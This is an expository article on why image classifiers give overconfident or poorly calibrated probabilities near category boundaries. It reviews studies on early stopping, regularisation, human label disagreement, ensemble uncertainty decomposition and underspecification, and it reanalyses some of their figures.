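The same training run produces much better models before it ends. Wu and colleagues prove that if training stops at a suitable moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, the loss and error rate on new data were low at a suitable stopping point and rose once the model began to fit every label.

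In the proof, the suitable time to stop training depends on the true weights, which no developer knows. In practice, developers decide when to stop by checking results on held-out data, and the best time depends on the measure they use. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) separates the loss into calibration error and refinement error, the part that remains after calibration is corrected. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the two errors are lowest at different penalty strengths. Because a later correction can easily remove the calibration error, the paper proposes choosing the model with the lowest refinement error and then calibrating it. In one example, its mathematical model predicts that this lowers the final loss by 2%.

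### From duck to rabbit

Blends of two categories let researchers observe the band directly. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) made 300 pictures by mixing an image generator's numerical representations of the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit". The share of rabbit in the mix ranged from 30% to 70%. They also varied the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the generator follows the phrases.

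Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". Hu and colleagues also tested eight image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each classifier, they averaged the probabilities of the duck classes and of the rabbit classes, then rescaled the two averages to sum to one. They used the result to simulate a forced choice for each picture, and fitted the same S-shaped curve to the people's choices and to the classifiers'.

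The table shows results for people and five of the classifiers at a guidance scale of 10. The band widths follow from the published slopes if we ignore the small allowance for stray answers in the fitted curves.

| | Share of rabbit at the boundary | Slope at the boundary | Width of the 10% to 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.47 | 6.35 | 0.17 |
| AlexNet | 0.44 | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| CORnet-S | 0.41 | 7.46 | 0.15 |
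| ResNet-50 | 0.43 | 8.39 | 0.13 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.43 | 8.75 | 0.13 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.44 | 9.20 | 0.12 |

Most of the classifiers changed from duck to rabbit over a somewhat narrower range than people did, but AlexNet, the oldest model, had a much shallower curve than people at the highest guidance scales. With blends of elephant and rabbit, the classifiers' curves were steeper than people's at most settings, but five of the eight were shallower at the highest guidance scale. Many of the published slopes lie above the upper end of their confidence intervals, so their exact values are not very reliable.

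All the classifiers also switched to "rabbit" with less rabbit in the mix than people did. On the fitted curves, a blend that divides people evenly would get an average of about 67% for "rabbit" from AlexNet and between 77% and 85% from the other four. A picture halfway between two categories for people can lie outside a network's band simply because the network draws its boundary elsewhere. The classifiers had no general trouble with generated animals. On pictures made from "a duck" or "a rabbit" alone, seven of them made no mistakes and AlexNet made one in 120.

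These curves probably understate how confident the networks were about individual pictures. Each point averages ten pictures at the same mix, so 80% could mean 80% for every picture, or nearly 100% for eight of them and nearly 0% for two. The rescaling also hides any probability that a classifier gave to the hundreds of other ImageNet classes.

People also switch abruptly from one category to another. *Categorical Perception* (2020) describes experiments with sounds, faces and dog-to-cat morphs in which the stimulus changes evenly, but the label people choose changes within a narrow zone. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) also notes that such studies often find a non-linear response. People are better at telling neighbouring stimuli apart near the category boundary than well inside a category.

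Networks can develop the same pattern. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) describes a small network trained on handwritten digits and tested on a series of images that gradually change from a 4 to a 9. After training, small changes in the image altered the network's internal activity most when the image was near the boundary between the two digits.

A classifier that separates 4s from 9s needs to respond strongly to the features that distinguish them, so a steep curve is not a defect in itself. It becomes a problem when someone reads the output as the share of people who would choose each label, and the network's curve is steeper than the human one or has a different midpoint.

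### Keeping the logits small

If growing logits narrow the band, anything that limits their growth should widen it. Weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared weights, does this most directly. In the one-dimensional example with clear examples at −1 and 1, a penalty of 0.005w² stops w at about 3.4. Bai and colleagues expect such a penalty to generally reduce calibration error if it shortens the weights without turning them too far from the right direction. They add that the best strength for calibration may differ from the best for accuracy.

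Early stopping has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues compare it with training to completion under a penalty of this kind. For each stopping time, some penalty strength gives weights of broadly similar length and direction. The lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and the directions by at most 45 degrees.

Label smoothing changes the targets instead of the weights. With two categories, a common version replaces the hard labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. The loss is then lowest when the labelled category has a probability of 95%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.94 between the logits, so training no longer pushes the logits to grow without limit. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) lists label smoothing among the methods that improve calibration by keeping predicted probabilities below 1.

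Smoothing limits confidence at the training examples, but the width of the band still depends on how far apart those examples are. With examples at −1 and 1, w stops at 2.94 and the band is 1.49 wide. With examples at −0.1 and 0.1, w stops at 29.4 and the band is 0.15 wide. Smoothing also gives the same 95% target to an obvious cat and to an animal that labellers disagree about, so it lowers the network's confidence without showing which inputs are ambiguous.

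Hui and colleagues add a different term to cross-entropy, the average squared logit of the categories other than the label. This keeps those logits near zero, although the label's logit can still grow. The combined loss gave better calibration than cross-entropy or a squared loss on 26 of 32 tasks in language, speech and vision. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 17.9% with cross-entropy to 10.9% for one network on CIFAR-100, but rose from 5.6% to 6.8% for another network on ImageNet.

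Wei, Xie and colleagues developed logit normalisation, which divides the logits by their overall size during training so that the network can no longer reduce the loss by scaling them up. They tested it mainly on inputs from outside the training categories. With a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, a normally trained network also accepted 49.5% of pictures from outside the training categories, averaged over six collections. A network trained with logit normalisation accepted 15.7%.

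That is a large gain, but it applies to unfamiliar pictures, not borderline ones. In the one-dimensional example, the method would remove the band if it were also applied at test time. The two logits can be written as wx/2 and −wx/2, and dividing them by their overall size gives the same two values at every distance from the boundary. The output would then jump from one confident answer to the other at the boundary.

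Training on blended pictures gives a network examples that lie between the categories. In the usual form of this technique, called mixup, each blend keeps its soft label, which Xie, He and colleagues deliberately hid, so the network is trained towards intermediate answers. *CalibrateMix* (2025) describes a version that chooses which pictures to blend with the aim of improving calibration. It reports that the expected calibration error on CIFAR-100 fell from 6.77% to 4.74% when all the training pictures had labels.

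### Newer networks can be underconfident

Trained image classifiers are not always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older designs on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were systematically underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a calibration error of only 3.8%.

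All three newer networks had first trained on a much larger image collection and also used newer methods of regularisation and of altering images during training. Hekler and colleagues did not separate these causes. Pretraining alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the older Vision Transformer had also first trained on a larger collection. The pattern did not hold for four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks, both old and new, were the best calibrated after further training on those images.

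These figures are averages over the whole test set, in which most pictures lie far from any given boundary. An answer also counts as right only if it matches the single official label, although many ImageNet pictures have several valid ones. A network can therefore be underconfident on average and still switch too sharply between two categories. In the duck and rabbit experiment, the ConvNeXt model switched more sharply than people did at every guidance scale. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, since Hu and colleagues describe theirs as trained on the standard ImageNet collection, while Hekler and colleagues used one with the additional pretraining. Neither study measured both average calibration and the response to blends in the same network.

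## Do networks register the cases on which people disagree?

A network that is too confident about every picture may still be less confident about those on which people disagree. If it gave 99.9% to clear photographs of cats and 97% to animals that labellers disagree about, the probabilities would be wrong, but a user could still use their order to choose which pictures to check. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, looked for this pattern in eight image networks and found that it was weak to moderate.

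### Eight networks and two sets of votes

Singh and Pakrashi used two collections with many human votes per picture. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes per photograph. FER+ has small grey pictures of faces, with up to ten votes each on which of eight expressions the face shows, such as sadness, fear or contempt. Its test set has 3,572 faces. The eight networks came from three design families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3) and had already been trained on other images. Singh and Pakrashi trained them further with a single hard label for each picture, using the official label for photographs and the majority vote for faces.

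The entropy of a picture's votes measures how much people disagreed about it. Entropy is minus the sum, over all categories, of each category's share of the votes multiplied by the logarithm of that share. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer and largest when the votes spread evenly. Dividing it by its largest value gives a score from 0 to 1. One stray vote out of 51 gives a CIFAR-10H photograph a score of 0.04, and one out of ten gives a face 0.16. The average scores were 0.075 for the photographs and 0.247 for the faces, each roughly what two stray votes would produce.

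Singh and Pakrashi then ranked the pictures by human disagreement and by several measures of the networks' uncertainty. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure of the networks' doubt | Correlation on CIFAR-10H | Correlation on FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network's probabilities | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Average of that entropy over all eight | 0.36 | 0.57 |
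| Entropy of the eight top answers | 0.32 | 0.42 |

A single network's confidence gave almost the same correlations as its entropy. Comparing the eight top answers did worse than averaging the entropies, because the top answers carry no information about a picture on which all eight agree.

The networks matched people better on faces, and Singh and Pakrashi note that only the faces had voted labels for training. But people also disagree far more about the faces. On CIFAR-10H, many photographs differ by only one or two votes, so their ranking is partly due to chance, which no network could reproduce. A second panel of people would show how high a correlation is attainable, but the study doesn't include one.

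Other methods have produced similar correlations. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, used one type of network per collection and found correlations of at most 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, at most 0.35 on a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, and almost zero on a third collection with only a few labels per picture. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 18 ways of estimating a network's uncertainty on ImageNet. For nearly all of them, the rank correlation with the spread of human labels was between 0.37 and 0.46.

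### Fifty-one people against eight networks

Singh and Pakrashi put more emphasis on a different result. They sorted the test pictures by whether the people were unanimous and whether the networks were:

| | People unanimous | People divided |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, networks unanimous | 33.1% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10H, networks divided | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| FER+, networks unanimous | 22.8% | 33.5% |
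| FER+, networks divided | 5.2% | 38.5% |

They call the 50.4% and 33.5% a critical failure, since people see ambiguity in these pictures while all eight networks give the same answer. But the CIFAR-10H figure depends heavily on panel size. One careless click among 51 votes is enough to count the people as "divided", while the networks have only eight chances to disagree.

Suppose that every voter, human or network, dissented independently 2% of the time on every photograph. Then 51 people would all agree on 0.98⁵¹, or 36%, of the photographs, and eight networks would all agree on 0.98⁸, or 85%. The reported figures are 35.7% and 83.5%. In this imaginary collection no photograph is more ambiguous than any other, and the networks are exactly as reliable as the people, yet the networks would be unanimous and the people divided on 55% of the photographs. Real photographs do differ in how much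 they divide people, but a figure of 50.4% cannot show that the networks missed it. (A count that tolerated a few stray votes would find far more agreement, which may be why Cheng and colleagues describe the labellers as unanimous on more than 80% of the same photographs.)

The objection is weaker for the faces, where the panels are nearly the same size. If ten people are unanimous on 28% of the faces, eight such people would be unanimous on at most about 36%. The eight networks were unanimous on 56%. They agree with one another more than people do, though this is expected because they all learned from the same voted labels.

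The table also contains evidence that the networks register some of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10H they were divided on 7% of the photographs on which people agreed and 22% of those on which people disagreed. On FER+ the figures were 19% and 54%. The networks were thus divided about three times as often on the pictures people disagreed about, so Singh and Pakrashi go too far in calling unanimity among networks "uninformative about ambiguity". But their practical warning is sound, because people still disagreed about 60% of the CIFAR-10H photographs on which the networks were unanimous, only slightly less than the 64% for the whole collection.

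A high confidence threshold sorts the pictures only a little better. The networks' average confidence exceeded 95% on 84% of the photographs and 49% of the faces. Human disagreement averaged 0.057 for these photographs and 0.156 for these faces, and the overall averages imply that it was about 0.17 for the remaining photographs and 0.33 for the remaining faces. The threshold removes many of the pictures people disagree on most, but one person in ten still dissents on a typical face above it.

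The networks usually gave the right answer even on images where they failed to show uncertainty. Most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of the 5,044 photographs in the 50.4% group, and on 103 of the 1,195 faces in the 33.5% group. Singh and Pakrashi reply that nobody knows the right answer in actual use, so a system that selects cases for review has to rely on the networks' uncertainty.

### Second choices

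A weak correlation could mean that the network has learned nothing about which pictures people disagree on, or that it has learned something but its final probabilities reflect it poorly. When people disagree about a CIFAR-10H photograph, their second most common answer usually names a related category, such as "horse" for a deer or "dog" for a cat. On FER+, people's top two answers often pair "neutral" with sadness or contempt, and the networks' divided answers fall mostly on the same pairs. People disagree most about categories such as deer and cat among the photographs and contempt, disgust and fear among the faces, and the networks are also most divided on these. Training on hard labels evidently teaches a network which categories are easy to confuse, even though the network is poor at ranking individual pictures by how much people disagree about them.

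Weiss and colleagues tested networks' second choices on pictures made to be ambiguous between two known categories. To make the pictures, they trained a generator on two categories at a time, such as the digits 3 and 8. The generator compresses each picture to a point on a plane, and training pushes the two categories into separate clusters. The generator can then turn points between the clusters into pictures that could belong to either category. They counted how often a network's two most probable categories were the intended pair.

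| Training pictures | Correct pair, digits | Correct pair, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 32% | 14% |
| Ordinary and ambiguous | 95% | 87% |

Ten categories form 45 possible pairs, so random guessing would pick the right pair about 2% of the time. Networks trained only on ordinary pictures do better than this, so they have some information about the right pair, but usually not enough to identify it. Networks with the same designs nearly always identify the pair when their training includes ambiguous pictures, so softmax does not prevent a network from representing a two-way split.

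The networks trained only on ordinary digits had an average entropy about seven times as high on the ambiguous digits as on ordinary test digits. They showed uncertainty more reliably than they identified the two digits each image could be. Some of the increase in entropy may be due to unfamiliarity, because these networks had not been trained on generated images.

### Inside the network

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Grossmann, Schmarje and Koch (2022) looked at the layer just before the logits. They generated 15,000 pictures of red, green and blue circles and ellipses. In 60% of these, the colour or shape lay between two categories, so the correct soft label was known exactly. They trained one network on the soft labels and another on hard labels that kept only the category with the largest share. They then plotted each network's internal features with t-SNE, which places points with similar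 features close together on a flat plot.

The network trained on soft labels produced six clusters, one for each pure category, around a ring of intermediate pictures. With hard labels, the colours still blended smoothly, but the intermediate shapes broke up into more separate clusters. Grossmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on 7,240 microscope images of mouse bone, with about 15 labels each. Again, the hard-label network placed clear images in clusters and ambiguous ones between them, but the transitions were less distinct than in the soft-label network.

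The hard-label networks' outputs matched the true soft labels much less well than these maps suggest. Grossmann and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the soft labels, with zero meaning a perfect match. On the generated shapes, the divergence was 0.41 with hard-label training and 0.04 with soft-label training. On the bone images, it was 0.79 with hard labels and 0.23 with soft labels. Together with the maps, this suggests that a hard-label network keeps some of the order between clear and ambiguous pictures in its features but loses much of it in its output. The maps are weak evidence, however, because Grossmann and colleagues judged them by eye and t-SNE can create or break up clusters when it reduces the data to two dimensions.

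A test by Weiss and colleagues suggests the opposite. They examined 16 detectors, each of which gives a picture a score that should be higher for problem pictures. They rated each detector by the chance that a random ambiguous picture scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. One detector, Dissector, trains a small classifier on every layer and checks whether the layers support the final answer. It reached 0.95 on digits and 0.88 on clothing, while the entropy of the output probabilities reached 0.97 and 0.92. Reading the inner layers in this way therefore gave no advantage over using the outputs. But these networks had trained on ambiguous pictures, so they had already learned to show the ambiguity in their outputs.

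*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) reports that the hidden-layer features of a single network, such as the image model CLIP, are enough to predict how differently other networks will represent the same picture. Disagreement between networks is a poor guide to disagreement between people, however. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) examined 21,448 ImageNet pictures that some models classify correctly and others do not. Human raters found ambiguous labels in 9.1% of them, compared with 8.8% of the whole validation set, but they checked only pictures that an automatic search had flagged as possible errors.

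None of these studies ran the most direct test, which is to train a simple predictor of the human votes on a hard-label network's features and compare how well the predictor and the network's own probabilities match the votes on new pictures. If the predictor did much better, the features would contain information about human disagreement that is not used in the probabilities. Recalibration, which adjusts the outputs after training, could not recover all of that information. For example, dividing every logit by the same number changes a two-category network's confidence levels, but not which pictures have the lowest confidence.

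### Two kinds of 50/50

Even when a network gives 50% to cat and 50% to dog, we can't tell from those probabilities what kind of doubt they reflect. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so logits of 2 and 2 produce the same probabilities as logits of 20 and 20.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the example of a weather forecaster to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. She can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, perhaps because it has rained on half of all similar days. Or she can have so little data that her estimate is unreliable. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More data would reduce only the epistemic kind.

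One set of probabilities cannot express both kinds, so researchers often train several networks that differ only in their random starting points and the order of their training examples. This is an ensemble. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the usual calculation. First average the members' probabilities and take the entropy of the result, which is the total uncertainty. Then take the entropy of each member's own probabilities and average those. The difference between the two numbers measures how far the members disagree:

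total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement between the members

The average entropy serves as an ambiguity score and the disagreement as an unfamiliarity score. Here is what the formula gives for "cat or dog", in nats:

| Probability of cat from each member | Total entropy | Ambiguity score | Unfamiliarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
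| 99% and 99% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The first two ensembles both give 50% on average, so a user who sees only the average cannot tell them apart. In the first, each member has learned that such pictures are evenly divided. In the second, each member gives a probability near 0% or 100%, so the answer depends on which member is used. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same contrast for three categories and corrects the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

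Overconfident members can make an ambiguous picture appear unfamiliar. The scores are interpreted on the assumption that members agree about familiar pictures and differ about unfamiliar ones, but when the band around the boundary is narrow, members can also differ sharply about a familiar picture that lies near it. If two members are versions of the one-dimensional classifier with a weight of 50, and their boundaries lie 0.1 to either side of a borderline picture, one gives "cat" 99.3% and the other 0.7%. Of the 0.69 nats of entropy, 0.65 then count as unfamiliarity, even if the training set was full of similar pictures. With a weight of 2, the members would answer 55% and 45%, and almost all of the entropy would count as ambiguity.

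### Ambiguous or unfamiliar?

Weiss and colleagues tested an ensemble of 20 networks on ambiguous pictures and on two kinds of unfamiliar ones. The corrupted pictures were ordinary ones that noise or other damage had altered. The invalid pictures were items of clothing for a network that sorts digits, and digits for a network that sorts clothing. In each cell, the first number is for the digit networks and the second for the clothing networks:

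| Score | Ambiguous | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy of the ensemble | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| Disagreement between members | 0.84 / 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Distance from training features | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |

If disagreement between members responded only to unfamiliar pictures, its score on ambiguous ones would be near 0.5. The score is close to that for clothing, but for digits it is 0.84, the same as for corrupted pictures, so high disagreement doesn't show whether a picture is ambiguous or corrupted.

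The detector in the last row, MDSA, does better and doesn't use an ensemble. It measures how far a picture's internal features lie from those of training pictures in the predicted category. It catches nearly all invalid pictures and gives ambiguous ones lower scores than ordinary ones. But Weiss and colleagues had put ambiguous pictures in the training set to make them familiar, so the test favours this kind of detector. The test would be harder with a classifier trained only on clear pictures, because ambiguous ones might also be unfamiliar to it.

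Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, applied the ensemble formula to FER+. They trained five copies of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, on voted labels. The ambiguity score had a rank correlation of 0.657 with human disagreement, measured as the share of votes that did not go to the winning expression. This is higher than any correlation in Singh and Pakrashi's study of the same collection, but the studies used different measures, so the comparison is inexact. Training on hard labels can therefore still produce a fairly good ranking of faces by how much people disagree about them.

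The unfamiliarity score also followed human disagreement, with a correlation of 0.586. The difference between the two scores' correlations is larger than chance would explain, but both scores clearly respond to the same faces. Their results were even closer in the other half of the test, in which Inoshita and Ueno damaged the pictures with noise, blur and similar changes. On average, the chance that a damaged picture scored higher than an undamaged one was 0.599 for the unfamiliarity score and 0.587 for the ambiguity score. At the strongest level of damage, the unfamiliarity score reached 0.699, against 0.663 for a single network's confidence, but it did worse than that network's confidence when part of the face was covered.

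Less artificial cases gave clearer results. The original FER+ images include 176 that show no face, and these had higher unfamiliarity scores than ordinary faces with a probability of 0.754. The ambiguity score averaged 0.555 on 81 images that annotators had marked as having an "unknown" expression, and 0.245 on ordinary test faces.

Inoshita and Ueno then used the two scores to sort faces. Their system rejects a face if its unfamiliarity score is high, reports a face as ambiguous if only its ambiguity score is high, and answers normally otherwise. When set to reject 70% of the damaged pictures, it kept 18.0% of the undamaged but ambiguous faces, while a rule that used a single network's confidence kept 9.8%. They present this as a 1.8-fold improvement, but rejecting 70% of all pictures at random would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. Both rules were therefore more likely to reject an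 ambiguous face than a damaged one, the mistake that separating the scores was supposed to prevent. A version with a trained router improved on the fixed threshold but was slightly worse than chance on kinds of damage absent from its training.

### Objections to the formula

Mucsányi and colleagues found the same overlap on a larger scale when they applied the formula to 12 methods that, like ensembles, produce several predictions for each picture. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous pictures than clear ones and networks therefore learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

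Two scores with a correlation of only 0.15 gave much better separation. One was the ordinary output of a single network, and the other was a distance from the training features, similar to MDSA, which was unrelated to human disagreement. The distance score was also the best at recognising corrupted pictures, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared on slightly stronger ones.

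Wimmer and colleagues object to the formula itself. They consider a learner with no information about a picture, for which every probability of "cat" from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The total entropy is 0.69, of which the formula assigns 0.50 to ambiguity and only 0.19 to lack of knowledge. The formula therefore counts complete ignorance mostly as ambiguity, though the learner has no evidence that the picture is ambiguous. By contrast, two members that are certain of opposite answers would get the full 0.69 for lack of knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity score is unreliable while the learner still lacks knowledge, which is when a user would most want to separate the two.

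Unfamiliarity is also difficult to estimate in real networks. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested networks that label every pixel of an image and found that the unfamiliarity score was far smaller than the ambiguity score for nearly all of them. The problem was milder for ensembles, whose members are trained separately, than for methods that derive several predictions from one training run. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimates of unfamiliarity become almost random when inputs are substantially ambiguous.

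*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) questions what the ambiguity score estimates. At best, the score approximates the entropy that would remain in the network's predictions after unlimited training data. This entropy can differ from the spread of human opinion because the predictions depend on the training labels. For example, if people split 70 to 30 on a photograph, the entropy of their individual answers is 0.61. But if each training label is the majority vote of 25 people, the best prediction gives the more popular answer a probability of 98%, and its entropy is 0.10. The members of a perfectly trained ensemble would all predict that 98%, so their scores would indicate a familiar, nearly unambiguous photograph.

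A larger ensemble would not change this, because every member learns from the same voted labels. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a related result for a language classifier with several prediction heads and a separate output trained directly on the variation in human labels. Adding heads left the correlation with human disagreement at about 0.78, but the correlation collapsed when the separate output was removed.

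## How does the definition of a label change what the network learns?

Every member of an ensemble learns what "cat" means from the same labels, which depend on how the labellers understood the word. Suppose two teams label the same photographs as "cat" or "not cat". The first team looks for cats one would cuddle, and the second looks for any member of the cat family.

| Picture | "A cat one would cuddle" | "Any member of the cat family" |
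|---|---|---|
| House cat on a sofa | Cat | Cat |
| Hissing feral cat | Not cat | Cat |
| Lynx cub | Labellers divided | Cat |
| Lion | Not cat | Cat |
| Plush cat | Labellers divided | Not cat |
| Small dog | Not cat | Not cat |

The images are the same in both columns, but the two definitions require different decision boundaries. Under the family definition, the lion, the lynx cub and the feral cat belong on the same side as the house cat. Under the cuddle definition, the boundary has to separate the house cat from the feral cat, even though they belong to the same species and may differ only in posture, expression and surroundings.

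Changing the definition also changes which cases are borderline. Some people would cuddle a lynx cub and others would not risk it. A plush cat is pleasant to hold, but labellers may disagree about whether a toy is a cat. Under the family definition, the lynx cub is clearly a cat and the plush toy clearly is not. A cat with a wildcat father is a borderline house cat, but it certainly belongs to the cat family, because both its parents do. The family definition is hard to apply to animals whose classification biologists dispute, such as fossil species close to the family's origin. A soft label is therefore valid only for the definition that the labellers used. If they split evenly on whether the lynx cub is a cuddle cat, a classifier for the cat family cannot reuse that 50/50 label, because the correct target for the cub is 100% "cat".

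Each definition also makes different features useful. Small size, softness and a home setting help predict the cuddle label. Under the family definition, they would lead a classifier to reject lions, so the shape of the skull, ears and muzzle is a better guide. The cuddle classifier still needs anatomy to exclude the small dog, which is also soft and at home.

### When both definitions give the same labels

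An ordinary image classifier never receives either phrase. Training computes its weights from the pictures, the labels and some random choices, such as the starting weights. If the collection contains only cars and house cats on sofas, both teams produce the same labels. If the random choices are also the same, training produces identical weights. Changing the definition therefore changes what this kind of model learns only if it changes the labels of some training examples.

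Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, state this formally for pictures of simple shapes. Each picture has a colour and a shape, and the label can name either one, so the same pictures can be used for two tasks. If every triangle in the training set is red and every square is green, the two tasks have identical training sets. Only a picture that breaks this pattern, such as a green triangle, can show which task a network has learned.

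Test scores can also hide the difference. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures and the two definitions disagree on 200 of them. The developer wants the family definition, but the network has learned the cuddle definition perfectly. It gets the other 9,800 pictures right and scores 98%. A second network that has learned the family definition but mislabels 2% of every kind of picture also scores 98%. On the 200 disputed pictures, the first network scores 0% and the second about 98%. If the test set contained only house cats and cars, the first network would score 100% and look better than the second.

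Researchers call this problem underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses the term for models that reach similar validation accuracy but can differ substantially on out-of-distribution inputs.

### What decides the answer on a lion

A network trained only on cats on sofas and cars must answer "cat" or "not cat" when given a picture of a lion. A linear classifier with two features illustrates what the answer depends on. The anatomy feature is 1 for a cat-like body and 0 otherwise. The home feature is 2 for something small, soft and indoors and 0 otherwise. Its larger value reflects an assumption that fur on a sofa stands out more in the pixels than the shape of a skull. Written as (anatomy, home), a cat on a sofa is (1, 2), a car is (0, 0), a lion is (1, 0) and a small dog on a sofa is (0, 2).

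The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. As Soudry and colleagues proved, long training moves such a classifier towards the maximum-margin boundary. The table gives the weights for that boundary, scaled so that the nearest training examples have totals of 1 and −1:

| Training pictures | Anatomy weight | Home weight | Constant | Total for lion | Total for small dog |
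|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa cats and cars | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.6 (not cat) | 0.6 (cat) |
| Also lions labelled "cat" | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 (cat) | −1 (not cat) |
| Also lions labelled "not cat" | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 (not cat) | 1 (cat) |
| Also lions and small dogs labelled "not cat" | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 (not cat) | −1 (not cat) |

In the first row, the classifier uses both features because both separate cats from cars, and it gives more weight to the one with the larger values. If anatomy had the value 2 and the home setting 1, the lion's total would be 0.6 and the classifier would answer "cat". The labels would be the same, so the answer depends on which feature has the larger values.

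The classifier's answer for the lion is also confident. The lion's total is 0.6 times as far from zero as a sofa cat's, and this ratio stays the same as the weights grow. When the classifier gives sofa cats 99.9% for "cat", it gives the lion 98.4% for "not cat", although no training label supports either answer for the lion.

Adding lions labelled "cat" to the training set reduces the home weight to zero, while adding them as "not cat" reduces the anatomy weight to zero. The third classifier has learned that lions are not cuddle cats, but it labels the small dog a cat because everything soft and at home in its training set was a cat. It learns to use both features only when the training set also includes dogs.

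Neural networks build their own features, so a developer can't read the answer from a table like this one. But experiments show that they are much more likely to rely on some features than others. Scimeca and colleagues made a training set in which an object's colour, size, shape and orientation each perfectly predicted its label. They trained three kinds of network on it, ten times each, then tested them on pictures with mixed features, such as the colour of one class and the shape of another.

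All three kinds of network sorted the mixed pictures by colour almost perfectly. The answers from two of them, a plain feed-forward network and a Vision Transformer, matched each of the other features 33.3% of the time, which is chance for three classes. The third, a ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the predictive features, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, the networks tended to rely most on ethnicity.

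Their explanation is that more of the possible settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at the simple one. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a rule. The networks' preferences matched estimates of the features' complexity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the preference for simple rules simplicity bias or shortcut bias.

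It is hard to predict how this will affect the network's answer for the lion. The network might separate sofa cats from cars by the indoor background, and then reject a lion on grass. Or it might use the texture of fur, and then accept both the lion and the small dog. Both rules fit the training labels, though neither is the cuddle definition or the family definition.

### The same training data can lead to different rules

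Simplicity does not always determine which rule a network learns. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted all one million training strings. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to pair with an earlier opening one. The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "())" satisfies neither. The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule, and the training set contained no such strings.

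All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings similar to the training ones. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings for which the counting and nesting rules give different labels. One group of models labelled nearly all of these strings true, matching the counting rule, while another labelled most of them false, matching the nesting rule.

A third, small group of models used only the first symbol and answered "true" if it was an opening parenthesis. This rule gets only half of the false training strings right, so the models cannot have used it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If an image classifier did the same, its answer on a lion could follow a rule it never used on the test set.

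Which rule a model learned depended on its number of layers, the strength of weight decay and the random seed. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, while two- and three-layer models could learn either rule. Weight decay made the nesting rule more common in two-layer models but favoured the counting rule in one- and three-layer models. The simplest rule for one network may therefore not be the simplest for another.

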